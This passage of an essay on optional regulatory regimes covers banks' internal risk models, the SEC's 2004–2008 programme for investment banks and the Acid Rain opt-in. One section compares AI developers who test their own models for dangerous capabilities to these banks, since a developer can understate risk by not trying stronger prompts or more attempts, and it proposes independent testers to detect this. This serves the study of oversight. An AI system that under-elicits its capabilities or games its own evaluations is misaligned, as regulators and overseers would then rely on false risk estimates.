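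Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year and found that default estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower under the internal approach. At the median estimate of 0.38 per cent, correcting this gap would raise the capital required for a €100 loan from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09. The shortfall was much larger across the whole sample, because the worst errors occurred among supposedly very safe borrowers. Replacing the banks' estimates with actual default rates would have raised required capital from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion, an increase of 76 per cent.

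The underestimation was also greatest where banks had most to gain. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted a default rate of 0.06 per cent, but the actual rate was 0.53 per cent, nearly nine times as high. Random error in honestly built models could produce part of this result, since sorting loans by estimate puts those with estimates that are too low in the lowest group. But such error should also make the banks overestimate defaults in the highest group, where actual defaults were still about 1.2 times the estimate.

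Banks with little spare capital estimated a lower chance of default than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point higher reported a chance of default about 2 per cent higher, for example 1.02 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Because all 45 banks had chosen the same regime, the supervisor could not tell from that choice which ones would understate risk most, but their capital ratios were a clue.

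### How joining changed the estimates

Banks using the internal approach underestimated defaults mainly on new loans. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a company's estimated chance of default when its existing loan moved from one approach to the other. Under the internal approach, banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans issued in the year before it. In 2010 the difference was about 1 point. Loans under fixed weights showed no such difference.

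One possible mechanism is that loan officers leave out what bankers call soft information, such as doubts about a company's management. They have a reason to do so if an unfavourable judgment raises the capital requirement. The bank can then run an approved model correctly and still underestimate the risk. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud.

This looks more like moral hazard than adverse selection. The same banks produced reasonably cautious estimates for loans outside the regime and low estimates for loans inside it, so the difference cannot come only from the type of bank that joined. The order in which portfolios moved might have biased the comparison, because banks started with the models they had the most data for. However, those models were better at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, so one would expect them to underestimate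 defaults less than the other models.

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it. For the same company in the same year, rates were between 1 and 2 percentage points higher on loans under the internal approach. This counts against another possible explanation, the *winner's curse*. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so the winning estimates would be too low even if every bank was honest. But a bank that sincerely underestimated risk should charge a low rate. The interest rate evidence is less solid than the default figures, because Behn and colleagues had to infer rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

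The regime also led the 45 banks to increase their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others around the reform. The extra credit may have benefited borrowers, but Behn and colleagues do not weigh that benefit against the greater risk to the banking system.

The study's conclusions became more cautious as it developed. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) concluded that the reform had increased banks' credit risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) reported that internal estimates underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and that defaults and losses were both higher on loans made under the internal approach. The final article instead emphasises understated risk and the resulting loss of capital. The loans were at least as risky as those under fixed weights, but the difference in initial losses was small, and it was not statistically significant once the comparison controlled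 for both the company and the bank in each year. After banks adjusted their loss figures for whole portfolios, losses were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher under the internal approach.

Supervisors had approved the models but missed the problem. They examined each model separately, so they had fewer defaults to compare with the estimates, and they did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues say their results are consistent with supervisors being either naive or captured by the banks, but they lack the evidence to tell which.

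### When a penalty comes too late

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, asks how a regulator could make banks report their risk honestly. In his theory, a bank knows which of several risk models is correct, and the regulator sees only the model the bank reports. An optimistic model lets the bank lend more with the same capital. Colliard calls this a "hidden model" problem, to distinguish it from honest mistakes in modelling.

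The simplest remedy is a penalty for losses that would be very unlikely if the reported model were correct. If a bank says that losses above 3 per cent should occur once in a century and they occur twice in five years, it pays the penalty. Expected penalties then cancel the gain from understating risk, and in principle every bank reports the correct model.

The remedy can fail if the models differ mainly about rare, extreme losses. In Colliard's model, a bank with equity E makes loans of L at a gross interest rate r and borrows the rest at a gross rate r₀. If a borrower fails, the bank gets nothing back. The bank itself fails when the proportion of borrowers that fail exceeds θ, where

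rL(1 − θ) = r₀(L − E).

Suppose the bank lends €100 at 5 per cent interest and pays no interest on deposits. With €8 of capital, it can survive if up to 12.4 per cent of its borrowers fail. If it reports an optimistic model that lets it hold only €4, it can survive only up to 8.6 per cent. Suppose also that the optimistic and pessimistic models make almost the same predictions about ordinary years and disagree only about how often failures exceed 10 per cent. By the time the regulator sees evidence against the optimistic model, the bank that used it has already failed because of its low capital and is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay a penalty.

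Colliard considers three ways round this:

- The regulator can promise to rescue troubled banks that reported high risk, but not those that reported low risk.
- It can require so much capital from every bank that each would survive to pay its penalty.
- It can reward banks for reporting high risk, which means paying them an information rent, as in the menus for monopolists.

The first would achieve the ideal outcome in the model, but it requires the regulator to let some banks fail after promising to save others. If the regulator can't use penalties at all, Colliard advises making capital requirements less sensitive to what banks report.

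The theory also suggests how to distinguish strategic model choice from honest error. If banks choose models strategically, stricter capital requirements or stronger loan demand should lead more of them to choose optimistic models, because those models become more valuable. Neither change should affect honest modelling mistakes.

### Penalties for American trading banks

Regulators already penalize banks that underestimate their market risk, the risk of losses on the securities and other assets that banks trade. A bank estimates how much it could lose in a day, and if its losses exceed the estimate too often, its capital requirement rises by up to a third. The supervisor may also order it to revise its model.

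This penalty may be too weak to deter a bank determined to underreport its risk. Suppose a bank would need €300 million of capital if it reported its risk honestly, and the requirement is proportional to the risk it reports. By reporting half its true risk, the bank reduces the requirement to €150 million. The maximum penalty raises this to €200 million, still a third less than the bank would need if it reported honestly. Only the threat of having to revise its model, or of losing permission to use it, would give the bank a reason to be honest.

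*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) studied such models at 17 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2019. The more often a bank had underestimated its losses, the less likely it was to report switching to a model that would raise its capital requirement. After American regulators changed their rules in 2013 to capture market risk better, American banks' reported risk fell by 35 per cent and cases of underreporting rose by 50 per cent.

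Colliard's theory predicts that tighter rules will push banks towards optimistic models, and the American results fit this. Banks might have reported lower risk because they were trading less, but that alone would not explain why their losses exceeded the estimates more often. The sample is small, though, and other changes in regulation and markets after the financial crisis make it hard to attribute the whole effect to the 2013 rules. Sizova also cites Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, who found that banks with larger trading operations underreported their risk more between 2006 and 2013.

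### Fixed weights and the output floor

Fixed weights also have serious faults. Under the standardised approach, a €100 loan to an unrated company needs €8 of capital whether the company's chance of default is 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. The riskier company pays more interest, so a bank can earn more on the same capital by lending to riskier companies. Basel I, the 1988 agreement that Basel II replaced, drew criticism for this reason. It sorted all assets into a few broad classes, so banks gained by holding the riskiest assets in each class.

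Internal estimates reduce that incentive even if they are all somewhat too low. In the German data, the internal models ranked borrowers well but understated the overall level of risk, so a bank using them still needed more capital for borrowers with higher estimates. Responding to a Basel Committee proposal, the IIF (2016), a financial industry trade association, argued that capital measures should at least rise and fall with risk. It added that banks use these measures to set prices and plan their business, so a crude measure would distort those decisions too. The industry has an interest in lower requirements, but Behn and colleagues also accept that the reform may have improved how banks allocated credit between borrowers.

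The Basel Committee responded by keeping internal models but limiting how much they could reduce a bank's required capital. Basel II itself set a temporary floor for banks using the internal approach. According to the BIS text, this floor fell in stages to 80 per cent of a benchmark from the older rules. In 2017, as part of Basel III, the Committee agreed on a permanent *output floor*. Once it is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standardised approach would give. The Committee also raised the minimum probability of default that a bank may assign to a company from 0.03 to 0.05 per cent.

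If all of a bank's loans resemble the €100 loan above, with a standardised requirement of €8, the floor is €5.80 per loan. Under the newer table, an honest estimate of 1 per cent requires €6.56. Halving the estimate would save €1.61 without the floor, but only 76 cents with it. Lowering the estimate further would save nothing more.

The floor also makes an honest bank with very safe borrowers hold more capital. If its borrowers have a 0.1 per cent chance of default, its model gives a requirement of €2.11 per loan, and the floor raises this to €5.80. The bank could replace these borrowers with others whose chance of default was 0.7 per cent without needing more capital. A bank at the floor therefore has the old incentive again to pick the riskiest borrowers within a class.

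Colliard warns of a less direct problem with floors and with leverage ratios, which set capital as a share of total assets regardless of risk. These limits mainly restrict safe banks, because risky banks already need more capital. If safe banks lend less, interest rates rise, and riskier banks gain more from understating their risk in order to expand. His theory leaves open the empirical question of whether this effect is large enough to matter. He also notes that an earlier model by Blum reached the opposite conclusion, that penalties work best together with a leverage ratio. Blum's model had only two types of bank and two levels of loss.

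Governments have adopted the floor at different speeds. The EU began applying it in January 2025 at 50 per cent, raised it to 55 per cent for 2026 and plans to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, with longer transitional relief for some loans. The UK postponed its version until January 2027. The 72.5 per cent floor was not in force in the United States in 2026, but American law has a stricter limit. Under the Collins amendment, part of the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks calculate their requirements under both the standardised approach and their own credit models and must meet the higher one, so their models cannot take them below the standardised requirement. In 2023, American regulators proposed to stop banks using their own models for credit risk, but agreed to rework the plan after strong opposition from banks.

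### A simple ratio for small American banks

Since 2020, small American banks have had the reverse option of holding more capital instead of measuring risk. The *community bank leverage ratio* is open to banks with less than $10 billion in assets, little trading and few off-balance-sheet commitments. A bank that opts in does not have to calculate risk weights if its capital exceeds a set share of its total assets. Regulators originally set that share at 9 per cent and temporarily lowered it during the pandemic.

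The simple ratio is stricter for almost every bank. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets with an average risk weight of 70 per cent. To count as well capitalised under the ordinary risk-based rules, it needs core capital equal to 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, or $56 million. Under the simple ratio, it needs $90 million. The simple ratio would be easier to meet only if the average risk weight were above 112.5 per cent, which would be very unusual for a small bank.

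A bank that has $100 million of capital can join without raising more and avoid the paperwork. One with $70 million would have to raise another $20 million, which would probably cost far more than the paperwork. The option therefore attracts banks that already have plenty of capital. By 2025, roughly two in five eligible banks had joined. Others may have stayed out to keep a margin for growth, or because they had already paid for the systems that calculate risk weights. In November 2025, regulators proposed lowering the ratio to 8 per cent, partly to attract more banks.

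The sorting here depends on capital, which the regulator can already see on a bank's balance sheet, so the bank's decision to join adds little information about hidden risk. Once a bank joins, the regulator no longer receives its risk-weight calculations, and the bank can move into riskier loans without needing more capital. The high capital ratio gives some protection against this, because the owners have more of their own money to lose.

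### From loan defaults to AI evaluations

An AI developer that evaluates its own model for dangerous capabilities is in much the same position as a bank using the internal approach. The developer designs the test, runs it and reports a result that may determine which safeguards it must pay for. It can get a favourable result without falsifying anything. If an engineer suspects that the model would do better with more attempts or better prompts, the developer can choose not to try them, just as a loan officer can leave out doubts about a company's management.

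The German study suggests that a regulator could detect such a bias by giving the same AI model to its developer and to an independent tester whose obligations do not depend on the score. If developers consistently reported lower risk than testers across many models, and both had similar skill and access, the incentive would be the likely cause. The regulator could make this comparison before any accident occurred. It could also look for behavior that contradicts the reported risk, as the banks' interest rates did. For example, a developer might report low risk but place unusually tight restrictions on its own staff's use of the model.

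Risk estimates are much harder to check against actual harm for AI than for loans. The German banks' estimates implied about 4,200 defaults among the loans under the internal approach, and about 6,200 occurred. Even at a single bank with 1,000 loans and an estimated default rate of 1 per cent a year, a supervisor would expect 10 defaults a year and would soon become suspicious if there were 20. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and there is no comparable record of outcomes for catastrophic harm. Two developers may also test for different capabilities and set different thresholds, whereas a default means much the same thing at every bank.

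Less serious AI failures, such as successful jailbreaks, are common enough to count, so a regulator could ask developers to predict how often they will happen and check the predictions within months. This would expose a developer that was careless or dishonest about ordinary failures. But as with Colliard's banks, two developers could predict ordinary failures equally well and still disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. The regulator might learn which developer was wrong only after a catastrophe had happened.

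## The SEC's optional regime for investment banks, 2004–2008

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large securities firms use their own risk models to calculate capital, much as Basel II did for lenders. In return, a firm's parent company had to accept SEC supervision of the whole group. The SEC called participants *consolidated supervised entities*. All five large independent investment banks joined. By the end of September 2008, one had gone bankrupt, two had sold or agreed to sell themselves to commercial banks, and two were moving to another regulator.

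### Supervision in exchange for lower capital

The SEC regulated *broker-dealers*, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. No agency had clear legal authority over the parent companies of the big investment banks, although trouble at a parent or its other subsidiaries could cut off the broker-dealer's funding. The SEC couldn't force the parents to accept supervision, so it offered them an incentive.

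The default regime for a broker-dealer was the *net capital rule*, which is meant to ensure that a failing firm can repay its customers. According to *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, a firm subtracts its liabilities from its assets and excludes anything it cannot readily turn into cash. It then deducts a set percentage, called a *haircut*, from the value of each security it owns. Most firms with customer accounts must have at least $250,000 left, or 2 per cent of what customers owe them if that is more.

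The default rules for parent companies were much lighter. They mainly required filing information about the group, and the SEC barely enforced them. Bear Stearns, one of the five banks, collapsed in March 2008. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a subsequent audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that nearly a third of the firms that owed these filings had not made them. The staff tracked 146 broker-dealers but reviewed the filings of only six in depth.

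The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) let members replace most haircuts with a deduction calculated using a model. The model estimates a loss that the firm has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding over ten trading days, and the firm deducts at least three times that amount. A firm that owns $10 billion of securities with an average haircut of 10 per cent deducts $1 billion under the standard rule. If its model estimates the ten-day loss at $200 million, it must instead deduct at least $600 million.

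The saving could be larger for securities with no ready market, which the standard rule deducts in full. The SEC first proposed to exclude most of these securities from the models, but it relented after commenters objected.

To qualify, a broker-dealer needed at least $1 billion of capital before deductions for market and credit risk, and $500 million after them. It also had to warn the SEC if the first figure fell below $5 billion. The SEC set this warning level partly by looking at the firms most likely to apply, so it had a good idea who would join. The parent company had to:

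- open its books, and those of affiliates without another main regulator, to SEC examiners;
- run a risk-management system for the whole group;
- calculate the group's capital every month under the Basel standards, and warn the SEC if it was likely to fall below 10 per cent of risk-weighted assets;
- hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without new unsecured loans.

### Why joining revealed so little

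According to the Inspector General, the firms agreed to this because of the lower capital requirement and a European Union directive on financial conglomerates. The directive required foreign groups to show that a home regulator supervised the whole group to an equivalent standard. Without such supervision, an American investment bank faced extra capital charges in Europe or might have had to put its European businesses under a separate holding company. The SEC designed its programme to meet the directive's standard.

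Between December 2004 and November 2005, the SEC approved Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley to use the new method. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup also used it for their broker-dealers, but on lighter terms, because the Federal Reserve already supervised their parent companies.

The five independent banks had different fates. Bear Stearns ran out of funding in the week of 10 March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 15 September, Lehman announced it would file for bankruptcy and Merrill agreed to a takeover by Bank of America. Six days later, the Federal Reserve approved applications by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies under its supervision.

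All five banks joined, so the SEC could not infer these differences from their decisions. An observer who knew nothing else about the banks would have given each a one in five chance of being the riskiest, both before and after they joined. This is pooling, and it happened because safe and risky banks alike valued both benefits. Joining did distinguish the five from smaller broker-dealers, but the SEC already knew how large each firm was.

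A strict entry test might have separated the risky banks from the safer ones. Fryer's menu for AI developers depends on an audit that risky firms are much more likely to fail. The SEC's inspectors were supposed to verify each bank's application and check its risk management before approval, but the SEC Office of Inspector General found that the SEC had approved four of the five banks before the inspections were complete. Inspectors had found that Bear Stearns was not keeping its internal auditors' working papers. SEC staff agreed that they had to settle this before approval, but they never verified the bank's assurance that it had fixed the problem.

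There are about as few frontier AI developers as there were large independent investment banks. If the developers all joined an optional regime for the same commercial reasons, a regulator would learn as little as the SEC did about which was the most dangerous.

### The dispute over a 12-to-1 limit

According to a common account of the financial crisis, the 2004 rule abolished a limit that kept a firm's borrowing to 12 times its capital. Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that ran the programme, made a similar argument in *American Banker* in August 2008. If correct, this account would make the programme a clear case of an optional regime that caused harm.

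SEC officials replied that the limit had not applied to these firms. The net capital rule offered two ways of setting a broker-dealer's minimum capital, and only one of them limited its debts relative to its capital. The limit under that method was 15 to 1, and a firm had to warn regulators at 12 to 1. The five banks' broker-dealers used the other method, the 2 per cent test, which had existed since 1975 and restrained borrowing only indirectly, through the haircuts. The GAO also reported that neither the broker-dealers nor their parents had faced an explicit leverage limit, one that ignores how risky the assets are, before or after the programme began.

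The GAO's figures for whole groups support this. They give total assets per dollar of equity at each firm's financial year-end.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
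| All five investment banks | 28.6 | 21.1 | 24.0 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| Five large bank holding companies | 14.2 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 13.4 |

Goldman Sachs had a leverage ratio of 34.5 in 1998, six years before the rule, so the old regime allowed very high leverage. The GAO notes that three of the four banks it lists separately had higher ratios in 1998 than in 2006. This comparison somewhat favours the programme because it ends in 2006. By the end of 2007, Lehman, Merrill and Morgan Stanley had all passed their 1998 levels.

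Under the programme, the five banks' combined ratio of assets to equity rose from 21.1 to 30.5, so a 3.3 per cent fall in asset values, rather than 4.7 per cent, would wipe out their equity. But almost a third of this increase came in 2004, when hardly any of the banks could yet use the new method. Half came in 2007, when their assets grew by 17 per cent and their equity fell slightly. The GAO also notes that securities firms usually borrow more when asset prices rise, as they did in these years.

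The rule did let firms hold more securities against the same capital. In the example above, $1 billion of capital supports $10 billion of securities under the haircuts and nearly $17 billion under the model. The SEC expected deductions to fall substantially. But its staff later told the GAO that broker-dealers had generally not used the freed capital to take larger positions, and that most of their borrowing financed secured transactions with customers and trading partners. Officials at one former member said that the programme had lowered their haircuts but that they had borrowed because of market opportunities. Sirri (2009), the director of the division that ran the programme, testified that it had not reduced capital at the broker-dealers, which stayed solvent throughout. All these witnesses had reason to defend the programme or their own firm.

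The claim about a 12-to-1 limit is therefore wrong, but the programme may still have contributed to the banks' borrowing. Its effect is hard to measure because every large independent investment bank joined, leaving none for comparison. The commercial banks in the table are a poor substitute because they were in a different business and did face a leverage limit. The SEC could have made such a limit a condition of entry, but its staff said the agency decided against one partly because a simple ratio treats all assets as equally risky and encourages firms to move risks off their balance sheets.

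The ratios would also have been a poor guide to which bank was in the most danger. Merrill had the lowest ratio of the four in 2006 but had to find a buyer two years later. Morgan Stanley had the highest in both 2006 and 2007 but survived.

### What supervisors saw at Bear Stearns

Once the banks had joined, SEC staff met with their risk managers every month and received regular reports on their capital and risks. The SEC could therefore learn about a bank's risk by supervising it, even though it could infer nothing about that risk from the bank's decision to join.

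Before Bear Stearns joined the regime, SEC staff knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for several years and had exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that it borrowed heavily. They found that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, that its risk department was persistently understaffed, and that the bank was slow to update its models. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, SEC staff made no effort to limit the mortgage holdings or the borrowing. The SEC inspected the bank's group-wide risk management when the bank applied to join, but did not do so again before it collapsed.

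Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity standards until it collapsed. In early March 2008 it had as much as $21 billion in cash and easily sold assets, against a requirement of $5 billion. The requirement was based on the assumption that a bank might lose access to unsecured loans for a year but could still borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns' lenders then refused even secured loans, and it ran out of money within days. ThinkAdvisor (2009) quotes Sirri admitting that supervisors had not anticipated a run on a well-capitalised securities firm with high-quality assets.

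The bank had planned for a scenario closer to what happened. By November 2006 it had a 60-day stress test that did not assume it could get new secured loans, and it was trying to arrange committed credit in advance. It understood this weakness better than the SEC's test reflected, but it could satisfy the SEC by passing that easier test.

The SEC division that ran the programme called the audit fundamentally flawed. It complained that the auditors had relied on informal staff notes and had not interviewed its senior managers. It also argued that it was not its job to dictate a bank's business strategy, and that its liquidity requirement had gone beyond international standards. The Inspector General did not claim that supervisory failures had caused the collapse. Supervision also had some effect elsewhere. The GAO reports that reviews across the five banks led four of them to change their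 capital calculations.

### A supervisor that firms can leave

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme in September 2008, when none of the five banks was going to remain under its supervision. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme's authority, and blamed the lack of a law giving any agency power over their parent companies. In July he had asked Congress for a compulsory regime, with powers to set capital standards and force a troubled group to sell businesses.

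A member could leave on 45 days' notice, which the SEC could extend. If membership were worth $100 million a year to a bank, counting both cheaper capital and easier access to Europe, the bank would comply with an order to sell mortgage securities that earned $60 million a year. If the securities earned $150 million, it would do better to leave. The supervisor could therefore enforce only demands that cost a bank less than membership was worth. Under compulsory supervision, a bank could escape the same order only by giving up the regulated business.

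It is unclear how much this limit mattered in practice. None of the original members had withdrawn by the time Bear Stearns collapsed, and the European directive would have made leaving expensive. The Inspector General's expert found no sign that SEC staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008, so nobody knows whether it would have refused or left. The expert thought the staff had acted as though they had no mandate to demand more capital while the bank's ratio stayed above 10 per cent. The division replied that it had always believed it had broad authority to demand more.

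Compulsory supervision did not guarantee timely action either. The GAO cites a Treasury audit which found that IndyMac's regulator did not act in time when the savings bank, which failed in 2008, first appeared to fall below its required capital level. Cox's explanation also suited the SEC because it placed much of the blame on Congress.

The SEC, for its part, could threaten to expel a member and return it to the standard haircuts, but this threat would have been hard to use in a crisis. If a broker-dealer held $4 billion of securities with no ready market and its model deducted $1 billion for them, expulsion would raise the deduction to the full $4 billion and cut its net capital by $3 billion overnight. That could cause the failure the SEC wanted to prevent. Leaving voluntarily would reduce the bank's net capital by the same amount. The reduction would be smallest while the bank still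 held few of these securities, which is also when a supervisor would have had the best chance of stopping it from buying more.

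## The US Acid Rain Program: power plants that joined early by choice

In the 1990s, American power companies could put some of their generating units under new pollution limits up to five years before the law required it. The government gave each unit that joined tradable permits based on its past emissions. Most eligible units stayed out, so researchers can compare those that joined with those that didn't, which nobody could do for the SEC's investment banks.

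The limits came from the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which aimed to halve power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* caps these emissions at 8.9 million tons a year from 2000. Each permit, called an *allowance*, lets its holder emit one ton in the year of issue or any later year, and holders can sell the ones they don't need. From 1995 to 1999 the scheme was compulsory only for the 263 dirtiest large units. Nearly all other fossil-fuel units had to join in 2000.

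This was an outcome standard, since an owner could switch to cleaner coal, install equipment to remove the sulphur or buy allowances from someone else. Every unit in the scheme carried a continuous emissions monitor, so the government could check the outcome. That is impossible in voluntary programmes with no measured outcome, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care code. An owner paid $2,000 for each ton not covered by an allowance.

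### The baseline problem

To save money, an owner of one of the 263 units could bring other units it controlled into the program, which the law called *substitution*. If a unit outside the program could cut a ton of emissions for $50 and a unit inside could do so only for $150, the owner could make the cut at the first unit and emit a ton more at the second. The U.S. Code requires such a swap to achieve at least the same total reduction as without it.

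To meet that condition, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed a *baseline* for each unit that joined, meaning an estimate of what it would have emitted if it had stayed out. No monitor can measure this, so the EPA multiplied the unit's average fuel use in 1985–87 by the lowest of four emission rates: its actual rate in 1985, its permitted rate in 1985, the higher of its actual rates in 1989 and 1990, and the strictest limit already set for 1995–99. The original rule used only the two rates from 1985. The EPA added the other two after environmental groups complained that owners would receive allowances they didn't need.

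A hypothetical unit has a baseline of 10,000 tons but already emits only 7,000, because its owner switched to a cheaper coal that happens to contain less sulphur. The owner brings the unit into the scheme, receives 10,000 allowances, changes nothing and sells the 3,000 left over for $387,000, at the 1995 average price of $129 each. The buyer can now emit 3,000 more tons, so total emissions rise by that amount even though everyone has obeyed the rules.

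### Which units joined

*Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Montero, 1999) examines how owners used the option to join early in 1995, the scheme's first year. According to its working-paper version, they brought in 182 of about 620 eligible units.

| Sulphur dioxide, thousands of tons | Compulsory units (263) | Units that joined (182) | Eligible units that stayed out (438) |
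|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1985 | 9,302 | 1,377 | 2,104 |
| Emissions in 1990 | 8,683 | 1,272 | 2,386 |
| Emissions in 1993 | 7,579 | 973 | 2,505 |
| Emissions in 1995 | 4,445 | 853 | 2,884 |
| Allowances for 1995 | 7,215 | 1,329 | – |

Between 1985 and 1993, emissions fell by 29 per cent at the units that later joined and rose by 19 per cent at those that stayed out. The joiners' emissions fell mainly because railways had sharply cut their rates for carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest. Some states had also tightened their own limits. Even the EPA's stricter rule used emission rates from 1990 or earlier, so it did not account for the 299,000-ton fall in the joiners' emissions between 1990 and 1993.

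The joiners differed from the eligible units that stayed out in that their emissions had fallen since the years used for the baseline. Joining was not a sign of cleanliness. In 1985 the joiners emitted 2.32 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel, against 1.29 pounds for the units that stayed out, and they were still slightly dirtier in 1995.

Some of the units that joined also made real cuts afterwards. To estimate these cuts, Montero compared emission rates in 1993 and 1995 at 1,852 units, allowing for distance from the Wyoming coalfields, state limits and other differences. He treated 1993 as the last year before the option could have affected emissions, because the EPA began taking applications that February and needed at least six months to approve them. Joining was associated with an extra cut of about 21 per cent of a unit's 1993 rate. The same comparison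 for 1988 to 1993 showed no extra cut at the units that later joined, so a long-standing trend at those units doesn't explain the result. But the estimate is too high if some owners joined because they already planned to change coal in 1994 or 1995.

On this estimate, the joiners would have emitted 1,079,000 tons in 1995 if they had stayed out. They emitted 853,000, a real cut of 226,000 tons. They received 1,329,000 allowances, about 250,000 more than they would have needed without any cut. More than half of their surplus allowances therefore came from baselines that were too high. The split is uncertain, because the 95 per cent range for the real cut runs from 74,000 to 378,000 tons.

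Many units had both motives for joining, so Montero estimated how much each motive changed the chance of joining instead of sorting units into two groups. He used 316 coal-fired units with detailed cost data. An average unit had a 32 per cent chance of joining. The chance was 84 per cent for an otherwise average unit with one standard deviation more excess allowances. It was 70 per cent for one with an emission rate one standard deviation higher, which usually meant that cheap emission cuts were still available. The model classified 81 per cent of the 316 units correctly, compared with 64 per cent for a guess that none would join.

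Units also joined for a legal advantage, which for some was the most important reason. Coal units with certain common types of boiler that joined by January 1995 were permanently exempt from stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant, that were due in 2000. Of the 182 units, 104 gained this exemption. One year in the scheme was enough to secure it, and Montero expected many of the units that joined for this reason to leave in 1996.

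### The effect on cost and emissions

The real cuts cost about $55 a ton and replaced cuts worth about $129 a ton elsewhere, saving $16.7 million. They did not lower total emissions, since each ton cut freed an allowance for another unit to use. The excess allowances saved other owners a further $32.3 million in cuts they no longer had to make, but permitted 250,000 tons of additional pollution, either immediately or in later years. That is about 6 per cent of the whole scheme's 3.9 million-ton reduction in emissions in 1995.

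If each ton does $300 of harm and owners use the excess allowances in 2000, the harm is worth $51 million in 1995 terms. The option then made society about $2 million worse off, with a 95 per cent range from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million. That loss is too close to zero to call the option a failure on these assumptions. But $300 was only the allowance price people expected when the law passed. Estimates of the damage to health ran from $314 to $2,326 a ton, and the highest, from the EPA, implies a loss of several hundred million dollars. None of these figures includes what the EPA spent on running the option, which Montero says was not negligible.

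He blames much of the loss on the unforeseen spread of Wyoming coal and does not conclude that voluntary entry is a bad idea. I think this is fair to the EPA, but it would have been safer to plan for a surprise. If costs had moved the other way and emissions had risen everywhere, few units would have had excess allowances, but few would have joined either, because voluntary entry lets owners benefit when the baseline is too high and stay out when it is too low.

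### Setting allowances when baselines are private

A regulator can reduce the number of excess allowances by giving joiners less, but some units with cheap cuts will then stay out. Montero (1998), in *Optimal Opt-In "Climate" Contracts*, analyses this trade-off. In his model, only the owner knows a unit's future emissions without the scheme, u, and its cost of cutting one ton, c. If joiners receive a allowances and the market price is p, an owner that joins and makes the cut gains

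(a − u)p + (p − c).

The first term is the value of the excess allowances, or the cost of the shortfall if a is less than u. The second is the profit from cutting emissions. An owner whose cuts cost more than the market price will therefore join without cutting anything if a is greater than u, while an owner who can cut very cheaply will stay out if u is far enough above a.

As an invented example, suppose half of the eligible units would emit 7,000 tons each and the other half 13,000, and the EPA can't tell which is which. Each unit can cut 2,000 tons at $50 a ton, and the price of an allowance stays at $129. The table shows the totals for one unit of each kind.

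| Allowances offered to each unit | Who joins | Cheap cuts, tons | Net excess allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | The 7,000-ton unit | 2,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | The 7,000-ton unit | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 12,000 | Both | 4,000 | 4,000 |

A baseline of 10,000, the average, achieves no more cuts than 7,000 and gives away 3,000 allowances. At 12,000, the dirtier unit is 1,000 allowances short, but its $158,000 profit on the cuts exceeds the $129,000 it must spend on those allowances, so it gains by joining. Compared with the offer of 7,000, the extra cuts save $158,000 and emissions rise by 4,000 tons. The offer of 12,000 is better only if a ton of pollution does less than about $168 of harm.

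The regulator can avoid this choice if it also controls how many allowances the compulsory units receive. It can offer joiners enough to bring everyone in and take the expected excess, here 4,000 for each pair of units, away from the compulsory units. Total emissions stay the same and all the cheap cuts take place. The regulator needs to know only the average baseline, which is much easier to estimate than each unit's own. Montero proves that this gives the best possible result if it doesn't matter who pays, but the owners of compulsory units would object because they would be paying for the joiners' windfall.

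The EPA did not have this freedom because Congress had written each compulsory unit's allowances into the law. A regulator in that position should offer joiners fewer allowances and accept that some cheap emission cuts will not happen. If permits are expensive enough, the best offer may even be below the average baseline, so that total emissions fall.

A generous baseline can still be right in other cases. Montero considers a carbon market that Chile could choose to join, with an expected baseline of 24.1 million tons of carbon and a high estimate of 28.9 million. Offering Chile the high estimate would triple the expected excess, from about 1.5 to 4.8 million tons, but it would also double the expected savings to $1.6 billion, because Chile would be sure to join. The high estimate is the better offer if a ton of carbon does less than $245 of harm.

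### Charging firms that do not certify

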